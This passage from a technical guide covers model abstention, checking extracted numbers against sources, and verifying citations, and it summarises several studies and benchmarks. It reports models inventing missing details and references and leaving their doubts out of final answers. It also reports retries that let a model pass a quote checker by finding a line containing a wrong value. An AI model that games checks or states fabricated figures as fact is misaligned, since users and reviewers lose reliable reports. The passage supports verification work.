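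Another model judged whether each prose answer was an abstention, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on how often it abstained correctly. A prompt that described when to abstain increased correct abstentions without causing many unnecessary ones.

Training two models to reason at length made them abstain correctly 24% less often on average, even though it improved their accuracy on answerable questions. When a question lacked a necessary detail, they often invented one and calculated an answer from it. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't.

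Kirichenko and colleagues also followed a Llama-based model through its later training. Most stages improved abstention in most categories, but the model became worse at abstaining when the supplied text lacked a necessary detail, the category closest to a report without a Nordic figure. They suggest that the training data had too few such examples. A developer with a collection of documents could easily supply more.

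Models newer than those in *AbstentionBench* have a related problem. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. Every question also had a version that omitted the correct answer. Omitting it raised the abstention rate by only about five percentage points on average. When the correct answer was available, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Abstention therefore depended far more on the model than on whether the correct answer was available.

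The earliest training methods used examples. *R-Tuning*, a 2024 method that Usman cites, fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know". More recent methods use reinforcement learning, and many of them change the reward so that a guess no longer always beats an abstention:

- *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives "I don't know" a reward between 0.2 and 0.8 and tells the model in the prompt how cautious to be. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then a reward of 0.6 makes answering worthwhile only when the model has more than a 60% chance of being right.
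- *Abstain-R1*, which *EARS* (2026) summarises, rewards a model both for abstaining on incomplete requests and for asking a suitable follow-up question.
- *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) takes a less direct route, as its title explains. This fits a result from Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that letting a model reason for longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

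Any such method can make a model abstain too often, so the evaluation has to penalise unnecessary abstentions. *TIAR* (2026), another reinforcement-learning method, uses a score that combines the share of unanswerable questions the model abstains on with the share of its abstentions that are justified.

In Moon's experiment, the same fine-tuning helped Qwen2.5 7B but not OLMo 3 7B, so developers can't assume it will work on other small models. Moon's questions were short and factual, so neither result shows how a trained model would behave when filling in a form. Before relying on such training, a developer should test the model with its production schema on pairs of documents, one with the required value and one without it.

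## Tying numbers to their sources

A model that abstains at the right times can still copy the wrong figure when it answers. Numbers are the easiest claims to check automatically, because software can find them in a text, convert them to a common form and compare them.

### Checking one figure

The procedure for a figure from a document has five steps:

1. Software converts the document to plain text once, gives every page an identifier and stores the result. The model and the checking program then read the same characters, so a search can't fail merely because they used different conversions of one PDF.
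2. The model returns the value, the page and the exact line that contains the figure.
3. The program searches for that line on that page, ignoring differences in spacing.
4. The program parses the number in the line, which means turning its printed form into a quantity. "€18.2 million" becomes 18,200,000 euros, and an accountant's "(1,496)" becomes −1,496.
5. The program compares the value, unit, scale and period with those in the model's record.

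The program has to compare parsed numbers rather than strings, or it would find the value 8.2 inside "18.2". It also has to handle local number conventions. The scoring program in *Beyond Top-K* (2026) handles Indian digit grouping and converts lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million) before it compares figures. It then allows a difference of 0.5%, so it treats 48,964.89 and 48,964.9 as equal but would also accept 48,800. Requiring equality at the printed precision is safer for a figure that the model should have copied.

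The earlier record for Nordic revenue gives 18.2, "EUR million" and the second quarter of 2026. The program finds the record's quote on page 7 and parses it as 18,200,000 euros, which agrees with the record. If the model had written "EUR thousand", the two amounts would differ by a factor of 1,000 and the record would fail. The quote has no date, so the program checks the full sentence, which has none either. It then uses the period of the whole report, which also matches the record.

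The false record, which contains 16.9, also has a genuine quote and the right unit. But when the program extends the quote to the full sentence, the sentence begins "In the second quarter of last year". A rule that converts "last year" in a 2026 report to 2025 is enough to reject the record.

The date check works here because the date is in the same sentence as the figure. In a table, the date is in a column heading and the unit often appears only once, at the top of the page, so the line with the figure contains neither.

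### Small models reading company filings

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested how well small models handle such tables. Ten open models from ten developers, with 7 to 21 billion parameters, ran on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They answered 1,000 questions about 90 recent annual and quarterly reports that 45 large US companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Machine-readable tags in the filings give each figure's value, unit, scale and period, and these tags served as the answer key.

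Each question named an item, a company and a period, and came with three pages. For 125 questions, none of the pages contained the figure, and the right response was "not found". For the rest, the pages were the one with the answer, a neighbouring page and a random one. The models had to return a record containing a value, a scale, a page and a quoted line. A program accepted the answer if the record was readable, the page was one of the three, the quote appeared there word for word, and the quote contained the value. It didn't check the unit, scale or period.

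Nandula ran every model once in a plain setup and once with a retry, in which the program reported the failed check to the model and prompted it again. Five of the models also ran in a reasoning mode, in which they could write out their reasoning before answering. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of the 875 answerable questions with a correct and accepted answer. "Wrong" is the number of these questions with a wrong but accepted answer, and the last column gives the number of correct "not found" responses out of 125 in the plain setup.

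| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, retry | Accuracy, reasoning | Wrong, plain | Wrong, retry | Wrong, reasoning | "Not found" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7 | 84.5 | 74.6 | 36 | 36 | 16 | 124 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4 | 77.4 | 80.7 | 112 | 118 | 56 | 112 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3 | 76.2 | 81.3 | 64 | 72 | 38 | 121 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9 | 73.0 | 82.3 | 110 | 111 | 61 | 118 |
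| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7 | 69.6 | – | 77 | 86 | – | 124 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4 | 64.3 | – | 117 | 134 | – | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 62.7 | – | 102 | 124 | – | 110 |
| Phi-4 | 57.3 | 60.8 | – | 151 | 167 | – | 116 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 54.4 | 105 | 105 | 72 | 125 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1 | 17.3 | – | 70 | 70 | – | 121 |

The choice of model matters far more than its size. Qwen3.5-9B beat every other model in the plain setup, including gpt-oss-20b and the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4. (gpt-oss-20b can't switch its reasoning off, so its first two columns use the lowest setting and the third uses the highest.)

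Anyone relying on the checker needs to know what share of the answers it accepts are wrong. Across the ten models in the plain setup, the checker accepted 6,237 answers to answerable questions, and 944 of them (15%) were wrong. The share was about 5% for Qwen3.5-9B, 23% for Phi-4 and 32% for OLMo-3-7B, so how far an accepted answer can be trusted depends heavily on which model wrote it.

The models correctly answered "not found" for 93% of the absent figures. Llama 3.1 8B, which made up something in every trial of *PhantomFill*, gave the right response to 110 of the 125 questions. Having to quote a line may have helped, though a precise figure is also harder to guess than a crowd's mood. The models gave some other response for the remaining 82 absent figures, and the checker still passed 73 of those answers. In these cases the number is on the quoted line, but it belongs to something other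 than the requested item.

Most of the 944 accepted errors on answerable questions came from the correct line. In 57% of the errors, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, and another 30% used the wrong period or column of the right line. The remaining 13% were for a different item. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives in the first nine months of 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line, "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", but answered −2,874 million instead of 3,145 million. If the columns follow the usual order of a quarterly filing, the model took the figure for the first nine months of 2026.

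The evidence pages given to the models usually stated the unit. Only 30 of the answerable questions had a page without a statement such as "in millions", and excluding them lowers the share of scale and unit errors from 57% to 54%.

Accuracy also depended on where the figure appeared. It averaged 79% for current figures in the main financial statements, 46% for figures on business segments and 41% for numbers in running text. The analyst's Nordic revenue is a segment figure and could well appear only in the text, so the lower rates are a better guide for that task.

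Retrying requires a second call only for the failed answers, and it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.9 points. But it never reduced the number of accepted errors, and it increased that number significantly for four models. Across all ten models, the retries added 204 correct answers and 79 wrong ones that passed. About 28% of the newly accepted answers were therefore wrong, nearly twice the share among those accepted the first time. Nandula explains that a model can make a wrong value pass by finding a line that contains it.

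Reasoning mode reduced accepted errors for all five models, though the change for Nemotron could be due to chance. It also raised accuracy by 6 to 12 points for four of them, but the models generated 8 to 67 times as many tokens. The fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, lost accuracy because it reached the 8,192-token limit on 180 questions and produced no readable answer for 88 of them. On the 699 answerable questions where it finished, it scored 85.1%, compared with 84.4% on the same questions without reasoning. Reasoning still cut its accepted errors from 36 to 16.

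The study is a preprint by an independent researcher and has some weak points. An AI assistant reviewed the questions for quality, and nobody checked by hand whether the program had sorted the errors into the right types. The scoring ignores plus and minus signs, so a loss reported as a profit would count as correct. The models also received only three pages, including the right one. A system that has to find that page in a filing of a hundred pages or more will probably do worse.

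### Catching unit and column errors

Nandula suggests that the model should also quote the column heading and the statement of units, so that a program can check whether they fit the figure. The paper doesn't test this. In the Bank of America example, the answer −2,874 is the third number on the line. If the third column is headed "nine months ended September 30, 2026", the program could reject the answer, because the question was about 2025. Counting columns fails if the conversion to plain text drops an empty cell, so the stored text has to preserve the table's layout.

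To find the units, the program can look for a phrase such as "in millions" above the table and scale the parsed number to match. It also has to handle exceptions, since many US filings say "in millions, except per share amounts".

Periods are safest recorded as start and end dates. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of agents that fetch financial data, the most frequent error pattern is confusion between period conventions. For example, an agent asked for "fiscal Q1 2024" requests "Q1 2024" and gets the calendar quarter, which is a different three-month period if the company's financial year doesn't end in December. Start and end dates would remove the same ambiguity from "2026-Q2" in the Nordic record. They would also distinguish a quarter from the year to date, another common confusion.

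All this is unnecessary if the document has machine-readable tags, as SEC filings do. Software can take the value, unit and dates from the tag, and the model only has to select the right tag.

### Numbers that carry their own proof

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a World Bank method that checks each number in a chatbot's prose answer just before that number appears on screen.

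The application first fetches the relevant data as a claim set. Each claim has an identifier, an indicator such as GDP growth, a country or other entity, a date, a reference value and a unit. The prompt tells the model to wrap every number it takes from the data in a tag with the claim's identifier:

```html
<claim id="0328">5.69</claim>
```

The renderer, the software that displays the answer, looks up the identifier and compares the number with the reference value under a matching policy. It marks the number as verified if the two match and adds a warning if they don't. Numbers without a tag get no mark. The model can't add the mark itself, because the renderer ignores any ticks or "verified" labels in the text.

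A citation doesn't ensure that a number matches its source. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* points out that a model can cite the right dataset and still round, merge or misstate its values.

A policy can permit one or more of four rules. If x is the displayed number and v the reference value, they are:

- Exact: x = v.
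- Rounded to d decimals: round(x, d) = round(v, d).
- Alias: x × s = v, where s is a permitted scale, such as 1,000 for "thousand".
- Tolerance: x differs from v by at most δ or ρ|v|, whichever is larger, and the text includes a word such as "about".

Solatorio's example is the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024, with a reference value of 5.7%. The table applies three of the rules to four possible answers, with a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points:

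| Displayed text | Exact | Rounded to one decimal | Rounded to a whole number | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 6% | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| about 6% | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| 6.4% | fails | fails | passes | fails |

The plain "5.7%" fails the tolerance rule only because it lacks the word "about". In practice, a policy would permit exact matches as well.

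The last row shows a gap in the rounding rule as printed in the paper. The rule rounds both numbers, and at whole-number precision 5.7 and 6.4 both become 6. The renderer would therefore mark any value from 5.5% to just under 6.5% as verified, including "6.4%", which is 0.7 points too high.

If the reference value is 5.7, comparing the displayed number with the reference rounded to 6 correctly rejects 6.4, but it also rejects 5.7, the most accurate answer. It is better to round the reference value to as many decimals as the displayed number has. This accepts "6" and "5.7" but rejects "6.4" and "6.0".

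Developers can't avoid the issue by requiring exact matches, because databases often store more digits than anyone would print. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote 5.69 for a stored value of 5.69201612823412, and the renderer displayed a warning.

Solatorio proves that a number gets the mark only if it matches a claim under the policy. The guarantee covers only the number, however. If the model wrote that Malaysia's economy grew by 5.7% and tagged the figure with the Philippine claim, the renderer would mark it as verified. A reader could find the error by hovering over the mark to see details of the claim. Software could catch some of these errors by checking that the sentence names the claim's country and year.

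The method also depends on the model to add the tags. Solatorio doesn't measure how often models do this, and says only that early experiments suggest "reasonable recall" after prompting or light fine-tuning. If a small model tags half of its numbers, the other half will appear without a mark whether they are right or wrong, and users may learn to ignore the difference. Before adopting the method, a developer should measure what share of the numbers in a sample of answers have a tag. The World Bank publishes TypeScript and Python packages that make this trial easier to set up.

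### Letting software insert the number

A stricter design has the model write a placeholder, which software replaces with the value. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, called SymGen. The model receives the data as named fields and writes a field's name wherever its value belongs. For the quarterly report, it would write "Revenue in the Nordic countries was `{{nordic_revenue}}`", and the software would replace the placeholder with €18.2 million. The model can't get a digit wrong when it uses a placeholder, but it can still choose the wrong field.

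References rarely pointed to the wrong field in a test on summaries of 20 basketball games, whose statistics contain many similar numbers. Three of the researchers checked the references by hand and judged 99.8% correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.5% for GPT-4. When the researchers instead searched the data for each value in the finished text, they got only 35% and 46% of the references right, presumably because many fields have the same value. The same problem limits any check that only looks for a number somewhere in the source, such as the "groundedness" measure in *Beyond Top-K*. It can detect a figure that has no source, but not one that the answer attaches to the wrong thing.

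Placeholders lower the quality of answers, especially from weaker models. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary prose and 21 with placeholders, while GPT-4 went from 30 to 28. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues didn't test any open models, so their results don't show whether a small one could use placeholders well. In the tests on basketball games and invented biographies, up to 4% of outputs contained a placeholder that the software couldn't fill. It printed "undefined" instead, which a program can catch before anyone reads the text.

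The links from numbers to fields also help people check faster. When sixty people looked for planted errors in game summaries, they took 20% less time with the links but were no more likely to find the errors.

SymGen still lets the model decide which facts to report and what to say about them. In *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), software makes those decisions first. It turns finished statistical results into a list of claims, each with its evidence, numbers, direction (an increase or a decrease) and a limit on how strongly the text may state it. The software prints the numbers and directions itself, and the model writes only the connecting sentences.

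Fan and colleagues compared these "locked" claims with a template whose slots the model filled by selecting values from the data, much as SymGen does. Both versions used large models. In reports on 200 clinical-trial results, the rate of harmful fabrication, meaning unsupported statistical results, was about 2.5% with the template, 5.9% with free writing and zero with locked claims.

The researchers also checked by hand whether 120 reports per method gave the direction of the result correctly. Among reports that stated a clear direction, it was backwards in 17 of 119 template reports, 14 of 117 freely written reports and none of the 116 reports with locked claims. Inserting the right digits doesn't stop a model from writing that a value rose when it fell. Automatic scoring can miss such reversals. One report reversed the effect of a drug and still got a perfect score on a standard measure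 of factual support, because its numbers appeared in the source.

The locked claims had a built-in advantage in this test because the software printed a direction it had received as input. They had the same kind of advantage on reproducibility. Across repeated runs of reports on brain-imaging results, the numbers overlapped by 98.5% when the reports used locked claims and by 61.1% when they used the template. Fan and colleagues say they expected a very high value for their own method.

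Their brain-imaging data provide a better argument for the design. In one group of participants, 10,041 connections differed between obese and normal-weight people. After the analysis adjusted for body mass index, only 8 still differed, so the difference between the groups mostly reflects body mass index. A template can print 10,041 correctly and omit the 8, but the locked claim contains both.

Locked claims also used fewer tokens, about 12,500 input and 4,200 output per report, compared with 21,200 and 7,100 for the template. The main effort is defining the possible claims for each kind of report beforehand. The method also needs results that are already structured data. For a quarterly report in prose, a developer would first have to extract and check the figures with the five-step procedure, and any error the procedure missed would go into the finished text.

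### Figures that someone has to calculate

The growth rate of Nordic revenue doesn't appear in the quarterly report, so no quote can contain it. The program instead checks the two inputs in the "computed" record, 18.2 and 16.9, as it would any other stated figures. It then checks that they describe the same item in the same unit, for periods a year apart. It calculates the 7.7% only after these checks pass.

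Proof-Carrying Numbers doesn't cover calculated values, which Solatorio leaves for future work. An application could add a calculated result to the claim set with its own identifier, and the model could then tag it or insert it with a placeholder.

Handing the arithmetic to software helps most when the numbers are large. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues gave models 200 school mathematics problems and had them write their calculations as placeholders for software to evaluate. GPT-4 solved 95% of the problems whether or not it did its own arithmetic. On a version with numbers of up to seven digits, it solved 64% when it calculated in the text, 75% with placeholders and 79.5% when it wrote a complete program. The corresponding scores for GPT-3.5 were 53.5%, 60.5% and 73%. Many of the remaining placeholder errors were wrong formulas, which accurate calculation does not fix.

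*Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark based on SEC filings, has a separate error class for answers that use the right values with the wrong formula or arithmetic. The schema can limit such errors by offering a fixed list of named calculations, such as "growth" or "share of total", with software supplying the formula for each. The model then can't write a faulty formula, though it can still choose the wrong calculation.

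Wrong inputs are harder to notice, because the calculation itself looks perfect. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) gives an example in which Gemini had to fill in a table of several measures for a company, including the yearly growth of its net assets. It calculated

(1,311.76 − 1,355.79)/1,355.79 = −3.25%

The arithmetic is right, but the correct growth rate was −4.22%. Gemini took the second number from the neighbouring "Beginning Balance" column instead of looking up the same date a year earlier. A program that only repeated the calculation would have approved the answer, but one that also had the date of each input could have rejected it because the dates weren't a year apart.

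A program may also need to compare a growth rate that the company states with one that it calculates from the company's figures. The two can differ without either being wrong, because the printed figures are rounded. Nordic revenue of €18.2 million could be anything from €18.15 million to €18.25 million, and the previous year's €16.9 million could be anything from €16.85 million to €16.95 million. The true growth rate is therefore between 7.1% and 8.3%, and the program should accept any stated rate in that range.

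## Tying citations to real publications

Software can copy a reference's details from a public database, so a model has little reason to write them itself. The main design choice is how much freedom to give the model. It can choose from a closed list of supplied sources, search a database and let software copy the records, or write references freely for a program to check afterwards.

### Choosing from supplied sources

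Suppose the student from the opening example supplies six articles on soil moisture along with the question. Software numbers the articles and stores their bibliographic records. To cite an article, the model writes only its number, and the software prints the authors, title and journal from the record. If the model invents a seventh source, the software has no record to print.

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of the Claude models, describes a finer version that points to passages within a document:

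1. The developer sends the documents and turns citations on.
2. Software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, or keeps the blocks into which the developer has already divided a document.
3. The model writes its answer and marks the sentences or blocks that support each part, using a compact internal format.
4. Software converts each mark into the quoted passage and its position, which is a character range for plain text, a page range for a PDF and a block range for the developer's own blocks.

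The quoted words come from the document, so the model can't misquote it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* says that citations are guaranteed to point to valid places in the supplied documents. It also claims, without giving figures, that the feature finds more relevant quotes than prompting does.

The guarantee doesn't extend to claims without a citation. For data extraction, Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, such as "grass_color: green", and having code turn the lines into a record. The code must check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because either may be missing. A prompt that asks only for JSON may get few citations or none. According to the earlier version, the service rejects any request that combines citations with an enforced schema, so a developer who wants both should test the combination first.

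In the PDF version, scanned pages without extractable text can't be cited. The last page number in a range is exclusive, so a citation that runs from page 5 to page 6 refers only to page 5, and a program that prints both numbers will mislead readers.

Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes a similar feature that locates evidence less precisely. Each citation identifies a supplied document, but its start and end positions mark the supported words in the answer, not the passage in the source. If a 40-page report is supplied as one document, a reader learns only that the evidence is somewhere in the report. A developer can avoid this by supplying each page or paragraph as a separate document with its own identifier. By default, the model adds citations after finishing the answer. A faster mode adds them as the model writes, but Cohere describes these citations as slightly less precise.

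Both features belong to commercial services. A developer could build something similar for a small open model by putting a closed list of numbered sentences in the schema instead of pages, but would still need to check that the cited sentences support the answers.

### Copying a database record without the model

A closed list works only if someone has already found the sources. If the model searches for them itself, software can still keep it from altering what it finds. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a tool that connects a model to DBLP, a database of more than six million computer-science publications.

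If a researcher writes "Devlin paper from 2018" in a draft, the model searches DBLP, picks a publication from the results and sends its database key to the tool. The tool fetches the full record from DBLP and changes only the short label that the manuscript uses to cite it. When the model has chosen all the references, the tool writes them to a file and returns only the file's location to the model. If the model sends a key that doesn't exist, it gets an error message.

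Szeider tested the tool with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 papers, using vague descriptions such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The model worked in three setups. In one it had only web search, in another it searched DBLP but wrote the entries itself, and in the last the tool exported them. The table gives the average percentages from three runs:

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, tool exports |
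|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Not found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Missing details | 11.9 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| Incomplete author list | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| False details | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With web search alone, the model sometimes invented page numbers or replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". Access to DBLP stopped these errors, even when the model wrote the entries itself. Exporting the entries instead made them more complete, because the model often left out the DOI, volume or pages when it wrote them.

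The zeros in the last column are almost inevitable, since the answer key also came from DBLP. An exported entry matches the key whenever the model picks the right paper, and any mistakes in DBLP itself go unnoticed. The model picked the wrong paper in 15.7% of cases, which is the informative figure. The resulting references are hard to spot because every detail is correct for some real paper. Szeider attributes these errors to the ambiguous descriptions and expects fewer of them when the model can ask the user which paper they meant, which the test didn't allow.

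### Letting the model edit the record

Other systems give the model a database record and let it write the final reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how well this works for entries in BibTeX, a common file format for references. They gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the titles and authors of 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, naming only the first author when a paper had three or more.

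The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were right in every field. The error rate was 7% for highly cited papers, 18% for rarely cited ones and 35% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which were too new to be in the training text. The models searched the web for 97.4% of entries, so a lack of searching doesn't explain these errors. Rao and Callison-Burch think a model often finds the right paper and then writes the details from memory, though commercial services don't show where each detail came from.

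They then tried to correct the entries with clibib, a program that fetches records from scholarly databases through a service built for Zotero, a reference manager. In the first version, GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while they wrote. The table shows the approximate percentage of fields that were wrong or missing, averaged over the two models:

| Field | Without clibib | With clibib |
|---|---|---|
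| Issue number | 31 | 12 |
| DOI | 26 | 19 |
| Pages | 25 | 17 |
| Title | 22 | 20 |
| Volume | 21 | 12 |
| Journal or conference | 16 | 16 |
| Year | 15 | 14 |
| Entry type | 12 | 12 |
| First author | 10 | 10 |

Most of the improvement was in numbers that the models had left out or misremembered. Authors, years and journals hardly improved, probably because an error in one of those often means the model has the wrong paper. When the journal was wrong, the DOI was also wrong in 98% of cases. If the model looks up the wrong paper, clibib returns an accurate record of that paper. The models also introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been right before.

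The author figures are based on a lenient check of only the first author's surname. Requiring every surname to match would roughly double the error rate across the three models, from 9% to 20%, mostly because of shortened author lists and differences in how names are written.

In the second version, which worked better, software did the lookup and the model then revised its finished entry to match the record. Across all three models, the error rate fell from 28% to about 6% for issue numbers, from 25% to about 10% for DOIs and from 23% to about 10% for pages. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.

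Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the difference to separating the search from the revision. But the second version's software also looked up each paper by the URL, DOI or title in the benchmark's own records, which a real system wouldn't have. In the first version, the model had to find the identifier itself. This probably explains much of the improvement on errors where GPT-5 had copied a detail from a different paper. The first version corrected 15% of these errors and the second 57%. Without the right identifier, a system would probably do worse than 78.3%.

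Another problem is that much of the answer key came from the same Zotero service as the corrections. To test whether this inflated the results, Rao and Callison-Burch looked separately at the three disciplines where they had compared the key with a second database. The improvement there was larger than average, which is reassuring. But the comparison was far from complete, because the second database contained only 22 of the 250 quantum-computing papers in their initial sample.

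Once software has found the right record, it is simpler to save it directly, as Szeider's tool does, than to have a model retype it. The model need only suggest values for fields that the database leaves empty. All of these tests used large commercial models. A small model has the least to do when software exports the record, but it still has to search well and choose the right paper.

### Checking references afterwards

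A journal editor receives manuscripts whose references are already written, and some models work without access to a database. In these cases a program has to compare each finished reference with outside records, usually in this order:

1. **Identifier.** Look up the DOI and compare the title in its record with the title in the reference. It isn't enough that the DOI leads somewhere, because an invented one can belong to another paper.
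2. **Title.** If there is no usable identifier, search several databases for the title, ignoring capitals, punctuation and formatting codes.
3. **Authors.** Compare all the surnames, and allow for accents and different ways of writing compound names.
4. **Year.** Accept a small difference if a preprint came out before the journal version.
5. **Venue.** Use a list of alternative names, so that "BMJ" matches "BMJ: British Medical Journal". Rao and Callison-Burch needed 141 names for 40 journals and conferences.
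6. **Link.** Open any web address in the reference. If the page is missing, check whether a web archive has a copy.

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, evaluate a free online checker on the AtomGPT website that relies mainly on the title, authors and venue. A small language model, gpt-oss-20b, first splits the reference into fields. The program then searches Semantic Scholar and gives each candidate paper a score:

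S = 0.60t + 0.25a + 0.15j

Here t and j measure how similar the titles and the journal names are, and a is the share of the cited authors whose surnames appear in the candidate's author list. All three range from 0 to 100. A reference is labeled "verified" if its best candidate scores 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60.

The test used 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The checker labelled 66 of them likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified, so it caught 94% if "partial" counts as a warning. That rate may be optimistic because GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, had found these references with its own automated checker before a person confirmed them. The set probably lacks fabrications that are hard for software to detect.

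The authors gave most of the fabrications away. The average similarity was 62 for titles but only 8 for authors, yet the formula gives the title more than twice as much weight. It also replaces any missing field with the title's score. In two of the six misses, the title matched a real paper perfectly, one cited author in three matched, and the program found no journal name:

0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 33.3 + 0.15 × 100 = 83.3

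Both references therefore passed as verified. A reference with a real title would score 100 even with no readable authors or journal. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving the authors more weight and checking a reference more closely when its author list is missing.

They didn't test the checker on any genuine references. A program that flagged every reference would have scored 100% on this test, so the 94% doesn't measure false alarms. False alarms have at least two likely causes. A genuine paper scores zero if Semantic Scholar doesn't list it, and can also score zero if the service is too busy to respond. The small model may also split the same reference differently on different runs, which can change the label.

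### How many flags are right

The rate of false alarms matters a great deal because most references in most manuscripts are genuine. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 references are fabricated, and that a checker catches 94% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 3% of the genuine references. The 20 and the 3% are assumptions. The checker flags about 19 fabrications (0.94 × 20) and 29 genuine references (0.03 × 980), so only 19 of its 48 flags, or 39%, are right. In general,

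share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

where p is the fabricated share of all references, c the share of fabrications the checker catches and w the share of genuine references it wrongly flags.

The assumed 3% may be too low. Goyal, a Stanford student, found in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models* that a similar checker rejected about 7.7% of genuine references. The figure is rough because his test set had only 47 references. At 7.7%, only about 20% of the flags would be right.

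The next table keeps c at 94% and w at 3% and changes the number of fabrications:

| Fabricated per 1,000 | References flagged | Flags that are right | Fabricated share of references that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34 | 11% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 48 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 855 | 808 | 99% | 27% |

The first row is close to the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv in August 2025. At rates like this, a flag should only prompt a person to look the reference up. In the middle row, an editor who checks the 48 flagged references instead of all 1,000 will find 19 of the 20 fabrications. But an editor who rejected manuscripts because of flags alone would usually be rejecting the work of honest authors.

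The last row uses the rate Goyal measured for Llama 3.1 8B when it answered medical questions from memory. At that rate, nearly every flag is correct, but more than a quarter of the references that pass are fabricated, even though the checker misses only 6% of fabrications. The developer of such a model would do better to give it a closed list or a database.

### Sending failed links back to the model

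A checker can also return its results to the model for correction. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried this with web links in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They count a link as dead if it returns an error or the connection fails. A dead link with a copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, once led to a real page. They count a dead link without a copy as invented, although some real pages were never archived. They leave out pages that block automated visitors, because nearly all of these pages exist.

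Ten systems with web search each invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. The worst was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "deep research" mode, which writes long reports and averaged 113 links per question.

The researchers then gave three models a link checker and had them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are somewhat flattering for three reasons:

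- The checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links. In a sample of such links that the researchers opened in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share applies to all three models, it adds one to two percentage points to each final rate.
- A separate breakdown in the paper classifies 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links as dead or probably invented. It may include links that the model proposed and later dropped.
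- GPT-5.1 gave 11 links per question in this test, compared with 46 in an earlier test on a larger set of questions. Some of the improvement may come from citing less.

A weaker model may not be able to use the checker's results. In testing, gpt-5-nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of its links were still not live. With a small model, it is safer to have software delete failed links than to ask the model to replace them.

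A working link shows only that a page exists. The program still has to compare the page's title with the reference, because a model can attach a real address to an invented article.

### Using a checker as a training reward

If a program can score references automatically, a developer can also use the scores to train a model. Goyal did this with Llama 3.1 8B in a course project, which is not a peer-reviewed study. The model answered 1,479 questions about COVID-19 with references from memory, and a checker looked up each reference in Crossref and OpenAlex. Reinforcement learning then favoured answers with a higher reward:

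R = (V − 2I)/N − 0.1 × k/s

V is the number of references the checker accepted, I is the number it rejected, and N is the total. The last term is a small penalty for uncited sentences, where k of the answer's s sentences have no citation. An answer with no references gets −1.

On 40 medical questions that weren't in the training set, with four answers to each, the share of rejected references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. Of the 40 questions, 30 improved, so the gain doesn't come from a few easy ones. The model did best after 750 training steps and got slightly worse with further training. Goyal trained each model from only one random starting point and picked the best version using the same 40 questions, so the true gain is probably a little smaller. Using a larger model helped more than the training did, as Llama 3.1 70B had 68.5% of its references rejected without any such training.

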